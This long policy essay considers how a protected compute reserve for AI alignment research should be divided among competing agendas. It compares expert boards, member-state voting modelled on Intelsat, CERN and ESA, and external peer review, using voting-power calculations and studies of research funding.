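The nuclear safety board has somewhat more power. The Department of Energy must admit the board's members to nuclear sites and reply to their recommendations, though it may refuse to follow them. Suppose a board with these powers in an AI project recommended 15 units for scalable oversight and the leaders gave 5. The leaders would have to explain their decision in writing, which OpenAI's executives apparently never did when they turned down the Superalignment team. But if the reply were classified, few people outside the project could question the leaders about it.

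The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, makes binding policy. If the board's decisions were also binding, the leaders would have to provide the 15 units even if they thought the experiment was worthless. They might sometimes be right, and a charter that keeps them from cutting off good research would protect bad research too.

### A board for a US government project

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a civilian-led board of technical experts, with binding authority from an act of Congress. It would mainly decide whether the project may train a larger model or use a new one for particular kinds of research. Before each major step, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to proceed. The board could let them continue only by a supermajority. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that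 are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test. The board would not decide how the government used its AI against foreign rivals.

Below the board, the separate agenda teams would meet regularly to compare results, and they could merge if one direction looked especially promising.

Hastings-Woodhouse treats the choice of agendas as part of risk management, which she assigns jointly to the board, the safety teams, the project's leadership and a division for geopolitics, without ranking them. She gives a more definite procedure for research by AI systems, in which the safety teams would list the agendas to pursue and the board would approve or reject the plan containing that list. If AI agents come to do most alignment research, the board could end up with a veto over nearly the whole field. The distinction between board and leadership is also unclear, because a passage on reporting dangerous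 capabilities counts the board as part of the leadership.

A board with only a veto can vote only on agendas that others propose. If the safety teams leave agent foundations off their list, the board never votes on it, and those teams have little reason to propose an agenda that would compete with their own for chips. To protect minority agendas, a board would need the right to add one to the list and to hear directly from researchers whom the teams had turned down.

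Having one board both fund alignment research and rule on the safety of new models would also be risky. Suppose the members had given 40 of the 100 units to interpretability for three years, and engineers then presented a safety case that relied on it. To reject the case, the members would have to admit that the research they had funded most had not succeeded. Hastings-Woodhouse worries about a similar conflict elsewhere in the project and proposes a separate team to estimate risk. She cites a 1983 National Research Council report, which warned that people who both estimate and manage a risk may come to see it differently. The same reasoning seems to favour two boards, one for funding and one for safety rulings.

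### CERN and the European Research Council

A team that wants to run an experiment at CERN submits a proposal to a scientific committee. Different committees cover the Large Hadron Collider and the laboratory's smaller machines. Their members, physicists from many institutions, question the team and recommend whether to approve the experiment. The Research Board, chaired by the Director-General, then decides. The Director-General runs the laboratory and answers to a council of the member states, so CERN leaves the decision with its management.

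The arrangement came under strain in 2000. Physicists using LEP, then CERN's largest accelerator, saw hints of the Higgs particle and asked for another year. Keeping LEP running would have delayed the Large Hadron Collider, which needed the same tunnel. The scientific advisers were divided, and the Director-General, Luciano Maiani, closed LEP. When physicists found the Higgs in 2012, its mass turned out to be beyond LEP's reach, so Maiani had made the right choice, although nobody could have known that in 2000. A board with binding authority needs a rule for reaching a decision when scientific committees disagree.

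The European Research Council, which funds research across the European Union, has a more independent board, called the Scientific Council. The European Commission appoints its members, who are scientists, after an independent committee proposes names. They serve terms of up to four years, renewable once. The council sets the funding strategy and evaluation rules and chooses the experts who judge proposals. The Commission supplies the money but does not choose the projects.

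In 2020 the Scientific Council showed that it could resist its own president, Mauro Ferrari. He wanted a special programme on Covid-19, and the other members refused because the ERC lets researchers choose their own topics. Ferrari resigned in April and blamed that refusal. The members replied that they had already unanimously asked him to resign, partly because his outside work, some of it commercial, took up too much of his time.

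The Scientific Council gives each panel of experts a budget in proportion to the money that applicants in its fields have requested, so it largely avoids deciding whether physics deserves more than history. An alignment board would face that kind of choice between agendas. An AI project could not safely copy the Council's method, because agents can write proposals with almost no effort, and any team could enlarge its share by having them write more.

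### What nine votes are worth

The usual mathematical argument for deciding by committee is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to yes-or-no questions with one right answer. If each member is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often than any single member. As the number of members grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

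Take a board of nine whose members are each right 65 per cent of the time. The majority is right whenever five or more of them are. The chance that exactly k members are right is

C(9, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(9 − k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of nine. For five, six, seven, eight and nine members this gives 21.9, 27.2, 21.6, 10.0 and 2.1 per cent, which add up to about 83 per cent. Nine mediocre judges have become a fairly good one.

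Now suppose that half the time all nine members follow one shared signal, such as a famous paper, instead of judging for themselves, and that the signal is also right 65 per cent of the time. The board's accuracy is then the average of 65 and 83 per cent, or about 74 per cent, so half the gain over a single member is lost. Recruiting more members can't make up for this, because even a board of unlimited size would be right only 82.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than nine members who always judge independently.

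Shared signals can also make a unanimous vote less reliable than a split one. If sound and unsound agendas are equally common, the board in this model is right about 86 per cent of the time when it rejects an agenda by six votes to three, because a split shows that the members judged separately. When it rejects an agenda by nine votes to none, it is right only about 66 per cent of the time, hardly better than one member alone, because nearly all unanimous votes come from the shared signal. The supporters of a minority agenda therefore have good reason to ask how a unanimous board reached its view. Members could help by writing down their judgements before hearing anyone else's.

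The theorem also implies that majority voting reduces accuracy when each member is wrong more often than right. If nine independent members are each right 45 per cent of the time, their majority is right only about 38 per cent of the time.

Yes-or-no verdicts are a poor way to divide a budget, even when the judges are good. Suppose each of five agendas has a 30 per cent chance of working. A board that estimated those odds correctly, but funded only the agendas it expected to work, would fund none of them. It may be more sensible to fund several, and the right amount for each depends on what the others get, since a second team on the same problem usually adds less than the first.

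A majority may also have no consistent preference between budgets. Suppose three members rank three plans for dividing the 100 units in the order A, B, C, another three rank them B, C, A, and the last three rank them C, A, B. Plan A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by six votes to three. Condorcet discovered this problem too. Whichever plan the chair holds back for the final vote will win, so majority voting gives the chair a good deal of hidden power.

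### Specialists and their own fields

The board members who know most about an agenda will often have built careers on it. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examined whether reviewers' knowledge makes up for their partiality, using grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 2013 draft (Li, 2013) describes the method and gives detailed results, which may differ from the published ones.

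Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that reviewed them. Each committee had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Up to three members read each application first. If it passed that stage, they presented their opinions at a meeting, the committee discussed the application, and each member secretly scored it. The NIH then funded applications almost strictly in order of their average scores.

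To study favouritism, Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. NIH applicants often propose research they have nearly finished and tend to publish it whether or not they get the grant, so she could match applications to later papers and count the citations. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant's field if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Permanent committee members had similar qualifications to temporary ones but more influence. Because good applicants get more citations from everyone, Li compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members.

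Each additional permanent member from an applicant's own area raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Specialists were also better at recognising good work. Li's measure of this, a correlation, was more than 50 per cent higher for applicants with at least one permanent member from their area. If the committees had treated these applicants like any others, the quality of the research they funded, measured by publications and citations, would have fallen by two to three per cent. In the published abstract, Li concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

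Specialists do not always favour their own field. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on work closer to their own. Still, on Li's evidence, a project that excluded specialists to prevent bias would probably lose slightly more than it gained.

The results are worse for a minority agenda than the averages suggest. It may have no specialist on the board, so it gets neither the favouritism nor the better judgement a specialist would bring, and the board can't easily tell its strong proposals from its weak ones. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes Li's concern that researchers who expect a committee to be biased against their field will put less effort into that field. Giving one seat to a person who knows the agenda well might therefore help more than a general instruction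 to be open-minded. The NIH study doesn't show whether this would work for alignment, where citations are a much poorer guide to quality, partly because large schools of thought produce most of them.

### When a leading scientist dies

Eminent members can also discourage rivals without voting against them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how parts of the life sciences changed after a leading researcher died.

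"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined 452 star scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. An algorithm grouped papers by subject, using keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, and identified 3,076 small fields in which the stars had worked. The study compared these fields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars had survived. Publishing in the two groups had followed the same trend before the deaths, so a later difference was probably caused by the loss of the star.

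After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years the newcomers had made up for the collaborators' decline. Most came from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and wrote a disproportionate number of the papers that later became highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. But fewer outsiders entered the field after a star died if the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

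A board of famous alignment researchers could likewise deter people from applying with ideas that contradict the chair's best-known work. The board's records would show no unfair rejections, because those people never applied. Term limits may achieve little if a departing member's collaborators take over the seat. AI agents presumably don't fear anyone's reputation, but those in the Anthropic experiment crowded into the methods that dominate the literature, much of which the same eminent researchers will have written.

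The study covers thousands of small fields in the life sciences that outsiders could enter with an ordinary laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where costly equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. A consolidated AI project would be more like particle physics. Outsiders would need the board's permission to run a large experiment, so a star scientist on the board might do more harm than one in biology, though this is a guess.

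### Capture and legitimacy

A board whose members the project's leaders can't dismiss should resist pressure from the release schedule much better than the leaders would, but it is more open to capture by one school of thought. Appointing one supporter of each agenda would reduce that risk, but five members with five agendas could agree to take 20 units each and not question one another's proposals. A sixth agenda with no supporter on the board would then get nothing. Including a few members from neighbouring fields, who have no agenda of their own to fund, would make such a deal harder to reach, although they would judge the proposals less well.

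Researchers would probably accept a refusal more readily from respected scientists than from an executive with a product to release. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure for safety complaints that a project could extend to disputes over compute. It follows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, in which a panel of three people, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. Complainants can appeal, and they can stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

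Dividing the reserve is only partly a scientific question, so the project's funders have less reason to defer to scientists. A theory that needs ten years of work is worth supporting if dangerous models are twenty years away, but nearly useless if they are two years away, unless the government is willing to wait. How long to wait is a political choice. A legislature could make it openly by telling the board what time horizon to plan for, and let the board compare the agendas.

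### Expertise without a record of success

The most serious objection to a scientific board is that nobody knows who belongs on it. Nuclear engineers can learn from decades of accidents and safe operation, but nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that expertise in AI, especially in its large-scale risks, is much less settled than expertise in nuclear safety. Machine-learning researchers in general expect advanced AI later than researchers at the leading companies do and see less risk in it than safety specialists do. Most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk.

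She proposes selecting people for their specific understanding of catastrophic risks instead of their general publication record, which would exclude candidates who have never thought about the subject. But in the same survey, familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted how much risk a person saw, so a test of familiarity would also tend to select for a particular opinion about the risk. The people who passed might well be right, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they were.

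A project could instead test candidates for the board on old proposals. Candidates could read a few hundred of the agents' write-ups from the Anthropic experiment and predict their scores, and the project would see who did better than chance. But skill at judging post-training methods may not carry over to judging a theorem in agent foundations.

Recognising bad research may also be easier than ranking good research. Researchers who otherwise disagree can often agree that a proof has a gap, or that an experiment would give the same result whether or not the idea behind it was true. If experts can only recognise bad research, the board should decide which proposals are competent and have little discretion over how much compute each gets.

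The objection also applies to project leaders, who would have to choose their advisers from the same people. It is a reason to give any human allocator less discretion, and to require board members to record what they expect from each agenda when they fund it. Over several years, the accuracy of those predictions would show whose judgement deserved trust. But some agendas can be tested only on far more capable models, and for those the evidence may come only after the board has had to decide.

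## Nominees of the member states

If experts can't show that their judgement deserves trust, the governments that pay for an international project may prefer to decide for themselves. Each government would nominate a representative, and the representatives would either divide the protected compute or choose the people who do. Each country's influence would depend on the voting rule.

### How states vote

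Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council, whatever it pays. Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as Slovakia, which contributes less than one per cent. Other organisations weight votes by contribution. Many require a supermajority, often two thirds, for important decisions, which can give a large member a veto.

Suppose one country supplies 52 of the 100 units in the reserve and eight others supply 6 each. If each country has one vote, any five of the smaller countries could divide the whole reserve, although they supplied only 30 units. If votes follow contributions and a simple majority is enough, the large country decides everything. If a decision needs two thirds of the weighted votes, the large country needs the support of at least three others, and the eight smaller countries together cannot pass anything without it.

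Intelsat was founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members diluted its share, but a cap on their votes kept it from falling below 50.5 per cent. The United States negotiated with a small group of allies rather than through the United Nations, partly because it expected developing countries to favour giving each country one vote.

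Intelsat's governing committee tried to act unanimously, and when it could not, it decided most matters by a majority of the votes cast. On fourteen matters, the supporters' votes had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5 percentage points. These matters, listed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), included approving "budgets by major categories" and certain contracts. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States could not set the budget without some European support. If the committee failed for 60 days to agree on a budget category for the early satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, and the support of those three countries was enough.

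Forethought notes that in practice the members made most decisions unanimously. The United States had accepted that its control would be temporary. A permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the votes at 40 per cent.

### A treaty for an AI project

Forethought's 2026 proposal for an international AGI project, written by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts this model. The project would have nine founding members. Five already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Votes would follow ownership shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be for countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train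 frontier models of their own. Countries, companies and individuals that join later could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. According to the proposal's summary, major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought wants other countries to have real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. It thinks a US government would accept those terms and that the project would be less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

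The draft treaty at the end of the proposal lists nine major decisions:

- which company to hire to develop AGI
- what limits to put on the principles the AI is trained to follow
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
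- whether to amend the treaty
- how to enforce the project's agreements

Neither compute nor the budget is on the list of protected matters, so on a plain reading the United States alone could decide how large the alignment reserve is and which agendas get shares of it. That gives the allies less say than they had in Intelsat, where the budget was protected.

An allied government could argue that dividing the reserve is also a major decision, because the draft introduces its list of major decisions with the word "include". But the draft has no procedure for settling that dispute. If the members settled it by simple majority, the United States would decide whether it needed anyone else's consent.

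The allies might do better to use the project's responsible scaling policy, which ties further development to safety measures. The draft requires a supermajority to adopt this policy, and the allies could refuse to support it unless it reserved a fixed amount of compute for alignment. They could also ask for the treaty to include the reserve before they signed. Since amending the treaty is a major decision, the United States would then need other votes to take the compute back.

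The draft also omits the summary's requirement that six founders agree to major decisions, and requires only two thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight in what Forethought describes as work in progress. The omission matters because companies may own equity but not vote, and the text doesn't settle whether their equity counts in the total. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent and it didn't count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make even major decisions alone. The same could happen at the beginning, before the project had sold any of the 23 per cent.

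It is also unclear whether the countries in good standing would vote with their 10 per cent. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and offers non-members only a share of the profits and some other advantages. If their equity didn't count either, the United States would reach two thirds once companies had bought 12 of the 23 points.

Even if the United States controlled the reserve, its representative might not decide how to divide it. The project would contract development out to one or more AI companies, and unless the contract gave the decision to the member states, a company's executives would probably allocate the chips from week to week. The minority agenda would then depend on executives like those who turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Hiring two companies would help a little, because a researcher rejected by one could try the other.

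### Measuring the power of a vote

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote would change the result. It considers every combination of members that could pass a proposal, and counts a member as critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without that member. A member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

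Suppose that four blocs vote on how to divide the reserve: the United States with 52 points, the other founders with 15, the countries in good standing with 10, and countries that have bought equity with 23. Under simple majority, the United States can win alone, and the others cannot win without it. Its index of voting power is therefore 100 per cent, and the other three blocs each have an index of zero, although together they hold 48 per cent of the votes.

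If the decision needs two thirds of the votes, six combinations can win. The United States is critical to all six. The other founders are critical to two, the one in which they join the United States alone and the one in which the countries in good standing also join. The buyers are critical to the two equivalent combinations. The countries in good standing are never critical, because their 10 and the United States' 52 make only 62, and any combination that reaches two thirds with them would also reach it without them. Of the ten times a member or group is critical, the United States accounts for six, so it has 60 per cent of the power, and the other founders and the buyers have 20 per cent each.

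| Rule | United States (52) | Other founders (15) | Good standing (10) | Buyers (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds of the votes | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds of the votes, with the 23 points owned by companies and not counted | 100% | 0% | 0% | no vote |

The requirement for six founders raises the power of the eight allied founders from 20 per cent under the two-thirds rule alone to 50 per cent, as long as they vote together. If they vote separately, any four of them can block a decision, but the United States needs only the five that are easiest to persuade. Those five would still leave it short of two thirds of the votes. If the eight hold equal shares of the 15 points, five of them bring the United States to about 61, and it needs at least 5 more from the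 buyers or the countries in good standing.

Intelsat's own rule would have a different effect. The United States would at first need 12.5 points from others, and the countries in good standing would have only 10. After 60 days it would need only 8.5, so their points would be enough. A bloc with no power at the start of the dispute would gain some by waiting.

The index treats every combination as equally likely and ignores everything that happens outside the vote. The Netherlands would hold perhaps two per cent of the equity, but it has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought mentions withholding such equipment as a threat that could bring the United States into the project. The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. These are powerful threats against an American attempt to seize the whole project. But no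 government is likely to shut down a data centre because agent foundations got 3 units of compute instead of 8, so the allies would need votes in a dispute of that size.

A supermajority rule can also help a minority agenda through bargaining. If the United States needs another 15 points to approve a budget, a government that can supply them may ask for something in return, such as 8 units for an agenda its own scientists favour. It doesn't have to convince anyone that the agenda is sound. This gives unpopular agendas a way to get compute, including those that are unpopular for good reason.

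### The blueprint for a CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its members would be countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

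A Member Representative Board, made up of one political nominee from each country, would have ultimate control. The other members would have to approve each nominee by a supermajority. Each country's voting weight could depend partly on how much it had invested. Major decisions could require a weighted supermajority, and the founders would set the threshold. The European Commission might also have a seat and could break ties.

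This board would appoint and could replace the Executive Director, who runs the institution. It would also approve important decisions about building and releasing larger models. It would receive quarterly reports, but it would not run research or have authority over day-to-day decisions.

Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board, which despite its name would not be a board of AI alignment researchers, would check whether the institution was keeping to its purpose and advise on which research programmes to start. Its members would propose their successors, subject to the politicians' approval. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and their release, and would audit the safety rules.

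The Executive Director could overrule and dismiss the other four directors. One of those four, the Director of Research, would appoint a panel of outside experts for each programme. The programme directors would work directly below the leadership, which could not add another layer of management without the politicians' permission.

Petropoulos and colleagues also propose that at least 25 per cent of both compute and staff spending go to foundational research, such as interpretability, AI systems with mathematical guarantees on their behaviour, and more reliable reasoning. They expect resources to drift towards quick results without this commitment. The proposal sets a minimum size for something very close to an alignment reserve, and because the minimum is a percentage, the reserve would grow with the institution. The proposal is less clear about which research counts towards the minimum.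 Work to make a commercial model invent fewer facts could count as research on reliable reasoning and use up much of the 25 per cent. The blueprint does not give any of its boards the task of preventing this.

### One programme's path through the blueprint

Suppose the foundational share is 100 units and a mathematician wants 8 of them for a programme on agent foundations. She answers an open call for proposals, and the Director of Research, advised by the Mission Alignment Board, can turn her down at this stage. The selection principles may help her, because Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to take on problems that universities and companies would neglect, and would be satisfied if only about a tenth of the programmes reached their goals.

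If she is selected, she becomes a programme director on probation and has three months to work out a detailed plan. A panel of experts helps her and then recommends whether to approve the plan. The Director of Research chooses the panel's members and could pick sceptics or supporters of the agenda, depending on his or her own view of it. The leadership then decides, and the Executive Director can overrule the other directors.

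Next the leadership assigns the programme to a security tier. Research in the lower tier would usually involve partner universities across Europe. In the upper tier, an in-house team would do nearly all the work. Assignment to the upper tier could therefore end a programme that relied on outside mathematicians, even though the leadership had formally approved it.

Once started, the programme runs for five to seven years, much longer than the twelve-month renewals that would end slow research. The panel continues to evaluate the programme for the Director of Research. The leaders could presumably stop it if it missed its agreed milestones.

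The politicians never vote on the programme. To save or stop it, they would have to replace the Executive Director, which is far too large a step for a dispute over 8 units. The two expert boards can object, but their objections are not binding. So the institution's leaders allocate the compute, even though member states control the institution. The blueprint gives no right of appeal to a mathematician whom the leaders have refused.

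### Why the politicians are in charge at all

Much of the blueprint comes from Britain's research agency ARIA, whose board is not made up of national politicians. Petropoulos and colleagues depart from ARIA on this point because AI is becoming more political and even geopolitical. They think it is better to show this openly than to appear neutral while governments exert influence covertly. They also want citizens to be able to hold someone responsible for the institution's strategy, and they limit companies to an advisory role so that private interests can't take over.

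This argument is strong for decisions about strategy. Governments would surely try to influence a project this important, and a recorded vote is easier to criticise than a phone call. The argument is weaker for individual research programmes, because voters are unlikely to notice how their government voted on interpretability.

Petropoulos and colleagues also warn that too much political interference could stop the institution from working properly. Countries with significant influence over programme funding, for example, might favour projects that benefit their own industries. Their blueprint therefore keeps politicians out of daily decisions. They cite the European Space Agency (ESA), where a council of member states sets strategy and a Director General runs operations, as an instructive model.

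Yet ESA is also the best-known example of countries expecting their contributions to come back as contracts for their own firms. About 85 per cent of its budget goes to contracts with European industry, and under a policy called geographic return, each country's firms should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays. ESA measures this with a return coefficient, which is a country's share of the contracts divided by its share of the contributions. A country that pays 10 per cent of the contributions and wins 7 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.7. ESA's founding convention, signed in 1975, set an ideal of 1 and required corrective measures if a country fell below 0.8. The members later raised that minimum.

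The policy keeps governments willing to pay, because they can point to jobs at home. It also means ESA can't always hire the best firm. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which inspired the blueprint's research structure, recommended phasing out geographic return in space programmes. Draghi argued that it duplicated capacity and directed money away from the most competitive firms.

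Intelsat had a milder version. Under the agreement in the UK Treaty Series, the committee had to look for the best equipment at the best price. It also tried to spread contracts in proportion to each member's share, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. A rule like this is much safer when buyers can test what they are buying. Engineers can compare two satellite transmitters, but nobody has a reliable way to compare a control experiment with a theorem about goals. If officials treated every competent alignment proposal as comparable, they would allocate nearly all the compute by member share.

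If an alignment reserve followed ESA's original rule, a country that supplied 10 units could demand that at least 8 go to researchers at home. If its laboratories all worked on post-training, that agenda would gain 8 units because of where the laboratories are. If another country's only strong group worked on agent foundations, that minority agenda would survive by luck. The blueprint could face pressure to allocate compute by country even without a formal rule, because it promises to spread partner programmes and computing centres around Europe so that more countries benefit.

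### Sending a scientist with the politician

CERN tries to bring scientific knowledge into its political body, the Council, by having each member state appoint one scientific and one political delegate. Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, consider this balance one of six reasons for CERN's success. They also credit its founding treaty, its exclusively public funding and its freedom from control by any one country. They are campaigning for a CERN for AI, so they have reason to emphasise what CERN does well, and they do not test in their short article whether having both kinds of delegate improves decisions.

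Giving each country a political delegate and a scientific one would probably still help with the reserve. The political delegate can commit a government to ten years of funding, and the scientist can explain why an agenda might need that long. But the two delegates share one vote, and if they disagree, the government decides how to cast it. The scientist may also come from the country's largest AI laboratory and share its preferences. Choosing some of the scientists from neighbouring fields would help with this, as it would on a scientific board.

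CERN's treaty also suits long-term research because the member states can't easily change its terms. Petropoulos and colleagues would instead set up their institution under existing EU law, since negotiating a new treaty could take years. A reserve that one government could abolish in a single budget round would give researchers little security, even if it was set up quickly.

### Legitimacy

Nominees of the member states should do best on legitimacy, at least among the countries that have a vote, because the governments that supply the chips take part in the decision. A government that felt cheated could still leave. Intelsat's members could withdraw with three months' notice, provided they paid what they owed and a share of the costs already committed. A project that depended on a member's chips or data centres would have good reason to keep that member satisfied.

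*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, argues that the consent of states is not enough to give a global institution the right to make rules that others should respect. Many governments do not represent their citizens, and weak countries may sign a treaty because refusing would be worse. But a worldwide democracy is not feasible for now, so demanding one would make every existing institution illegitimate.

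Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard between these extremes. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not violate basic human rights, it must bring benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and its conduct must match its stated goals and procedures. It must also release enough information for outsiders to judge its performance and allow them to challenge the terms on which it is held to account.

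Judged this way, an American majority does not by itself make the Intelsat-style project illegitimate. All nine founders are democracies, and Forethought argues that the likely alternative is American control with no formal role for anyone else. This argument rests on comparative benefit, so it would fail if a fairer treaty were feasible. The countries outside the project are a harder problem. Forethought admits that the founders leave most of the world's population unrepresented and calls this unjust, but sees no other feasible way to get meaningful international control. It also says countries might join because they feared total disempowerment, a kind of consent that Buchanan and Keohane distrust.

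Secrecy about the reserve would do more damage. If the project announced that a fifth of its compute was for alignment but classified the list of programmes, outsiders could not check whether its conduct matched its goals. The blueprint would reduce this problem by making parts of the Mission Alignment Board's audits public and requiring a clear security reason for secrecy. A project could publish how much compute each agenda received without revealing what the researchers had found.

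### When a state backs an agenda the experts reject

Politicians are the least expert of the allocators, and nobody expects them to judge a proof. They would rely on advisers, who might have learned the same assumptions as everyone else in the field. Still, nominees from fifteen countries could bring more varied advice than nine board members who had all worked at the same three companies. If one of those governments supports an agenda that 14 of 20 evaluators reject, there might be several explanations for its support.

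The government may have a good reason. Its own scientists may have seen a weakness in the methods that leading AI companies prefer. It may expect dangerous systems to arrive later than the evaluators expect, which makes slow theoretical work more attractive. Or it may be more worried than other members about a particular failure, such as a model with hidden loyalty to the country that trained it. An American board could easily give that risk too little attention, and it could not judge from technical skill alone how much a smaller country should fear it.

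A member state may also want prestige, or want work for a national company whose hardware suits only one method. Governments have done much worse than waste money by favouring research for political reasons. In the Soviet Union, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko won Stalin's support for a theory of heredity that contradicted genetics. From 1948 the authorities suppressed genetics and removed many geneticists from their posts, and the field did not begin to recover properly until the 1960s.

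Most of that harm came from the state's power to stop the rival research. A government that can win only 8 of the reserve's 100 units for a doubtful agenda may waste those units, but it can't stop rival research. Under the Intelsat-style treaty, the smaller members would never have more power than that over the reserve, but a simple majority would allow the United States to fund one agenda and cut off the other four.

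The other members would also find it hard to tell whether a delegate had good reasons for supporting an agenda. A delegate who wants to help a company at home will still cite neglected risks, and colleagues who need that delegate's vote later may prefer not to ask questions. Scientists from outside the sponsoring country could at least check whether the proposed experiments were competently designed before the members traded votes.

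## External peer review

Under external peer review, scientists from outside the project score proposals, and their scores largely decide which ones get support. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a literature review which estimated that peer review allocates more than 95 per cent of academic medical research funding. With so much money at stake, researchers have studied the weaknesses of peer review for decades.

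### From the call to the cut-off

The funder first issues a call for proposals that sets out the scope and criteria. Its staff screen the applications, often from short outlines. Reviewers then comment on and score the remaining proposals, and a panel meets to discuss them. The staff rank the proposals and fund them from the top until the money runs out. A minority agenda can drop out at any of these steps, usually without anyone deciding to exclude it.

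A call for methods that reduce deception in current models already excludes most of agent foundations. Screening then puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. An interpretability researcher can assume the reader knows the field, but someone with an unfamiliar idea has to explain both the problem and the solution in the same few hundred words.

Funders usually average the reviewers' scores. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* describes 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences between 1999 and 2006. A median of ten reviewers scored each one, and the average determined which 227 got funding. An average doesn't show how much the reviewers disagreed. On a scale where 7 is best, scores of 7, 2 and 2 give the same average as 4, 4 and 3, about 3.7. One reviewer thinks the first proposal is outstanding and nobody thinks the second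 is more than adequate, but both probably miss the cut-off. ARPA-E's programme directors could consider the individual scores, whereas a funder that simply follows the ranking can't.

A panel meeting lets an enthusiastic reviewer try to persuade the others, but it also pressures that reviewer to lower a score that colleagues find eccentric.

Even perfectly fair reviewers would often leave a small agenda with nothing. Suppose the project receives 60 proposals that each ask for 5 units, so the reserve of 100 units can support 20 of them. Three of the 60 come from agent foundations. All 60 are equally good, which makes the ranking a matter of luck. The chance that none of the three is among the 20 winners is

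(40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58)

or about 29 per cent. If the project holds a new competition every year, the chance that agent foundations gets something three years running is only 36 per cent. An agenda with 30 proposals runs practically no risk of getting nothing. Reviewers judge proposals one at a time, so unless the project gives somebody the job of looking at the winners as a group, nobody may notice that an agenda has disappeared.

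### The Alignment Project

The closest working example is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and later contributions raised this to £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, so the fund allocates compute as well as money.

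UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges, which are how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The first is close to AI control, and the second covers most other alignment research. The fund lists questions under each for different disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and it also invited projects that were not on the list.

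UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria:

- relevance to the fund's objectives
- feasibility, including clear methods and expected outcomes
- innovation beyond incremental improvements
- actionability, meaning tangible outputs and a plan for getting them used
- a team and budget likely to deliver the project

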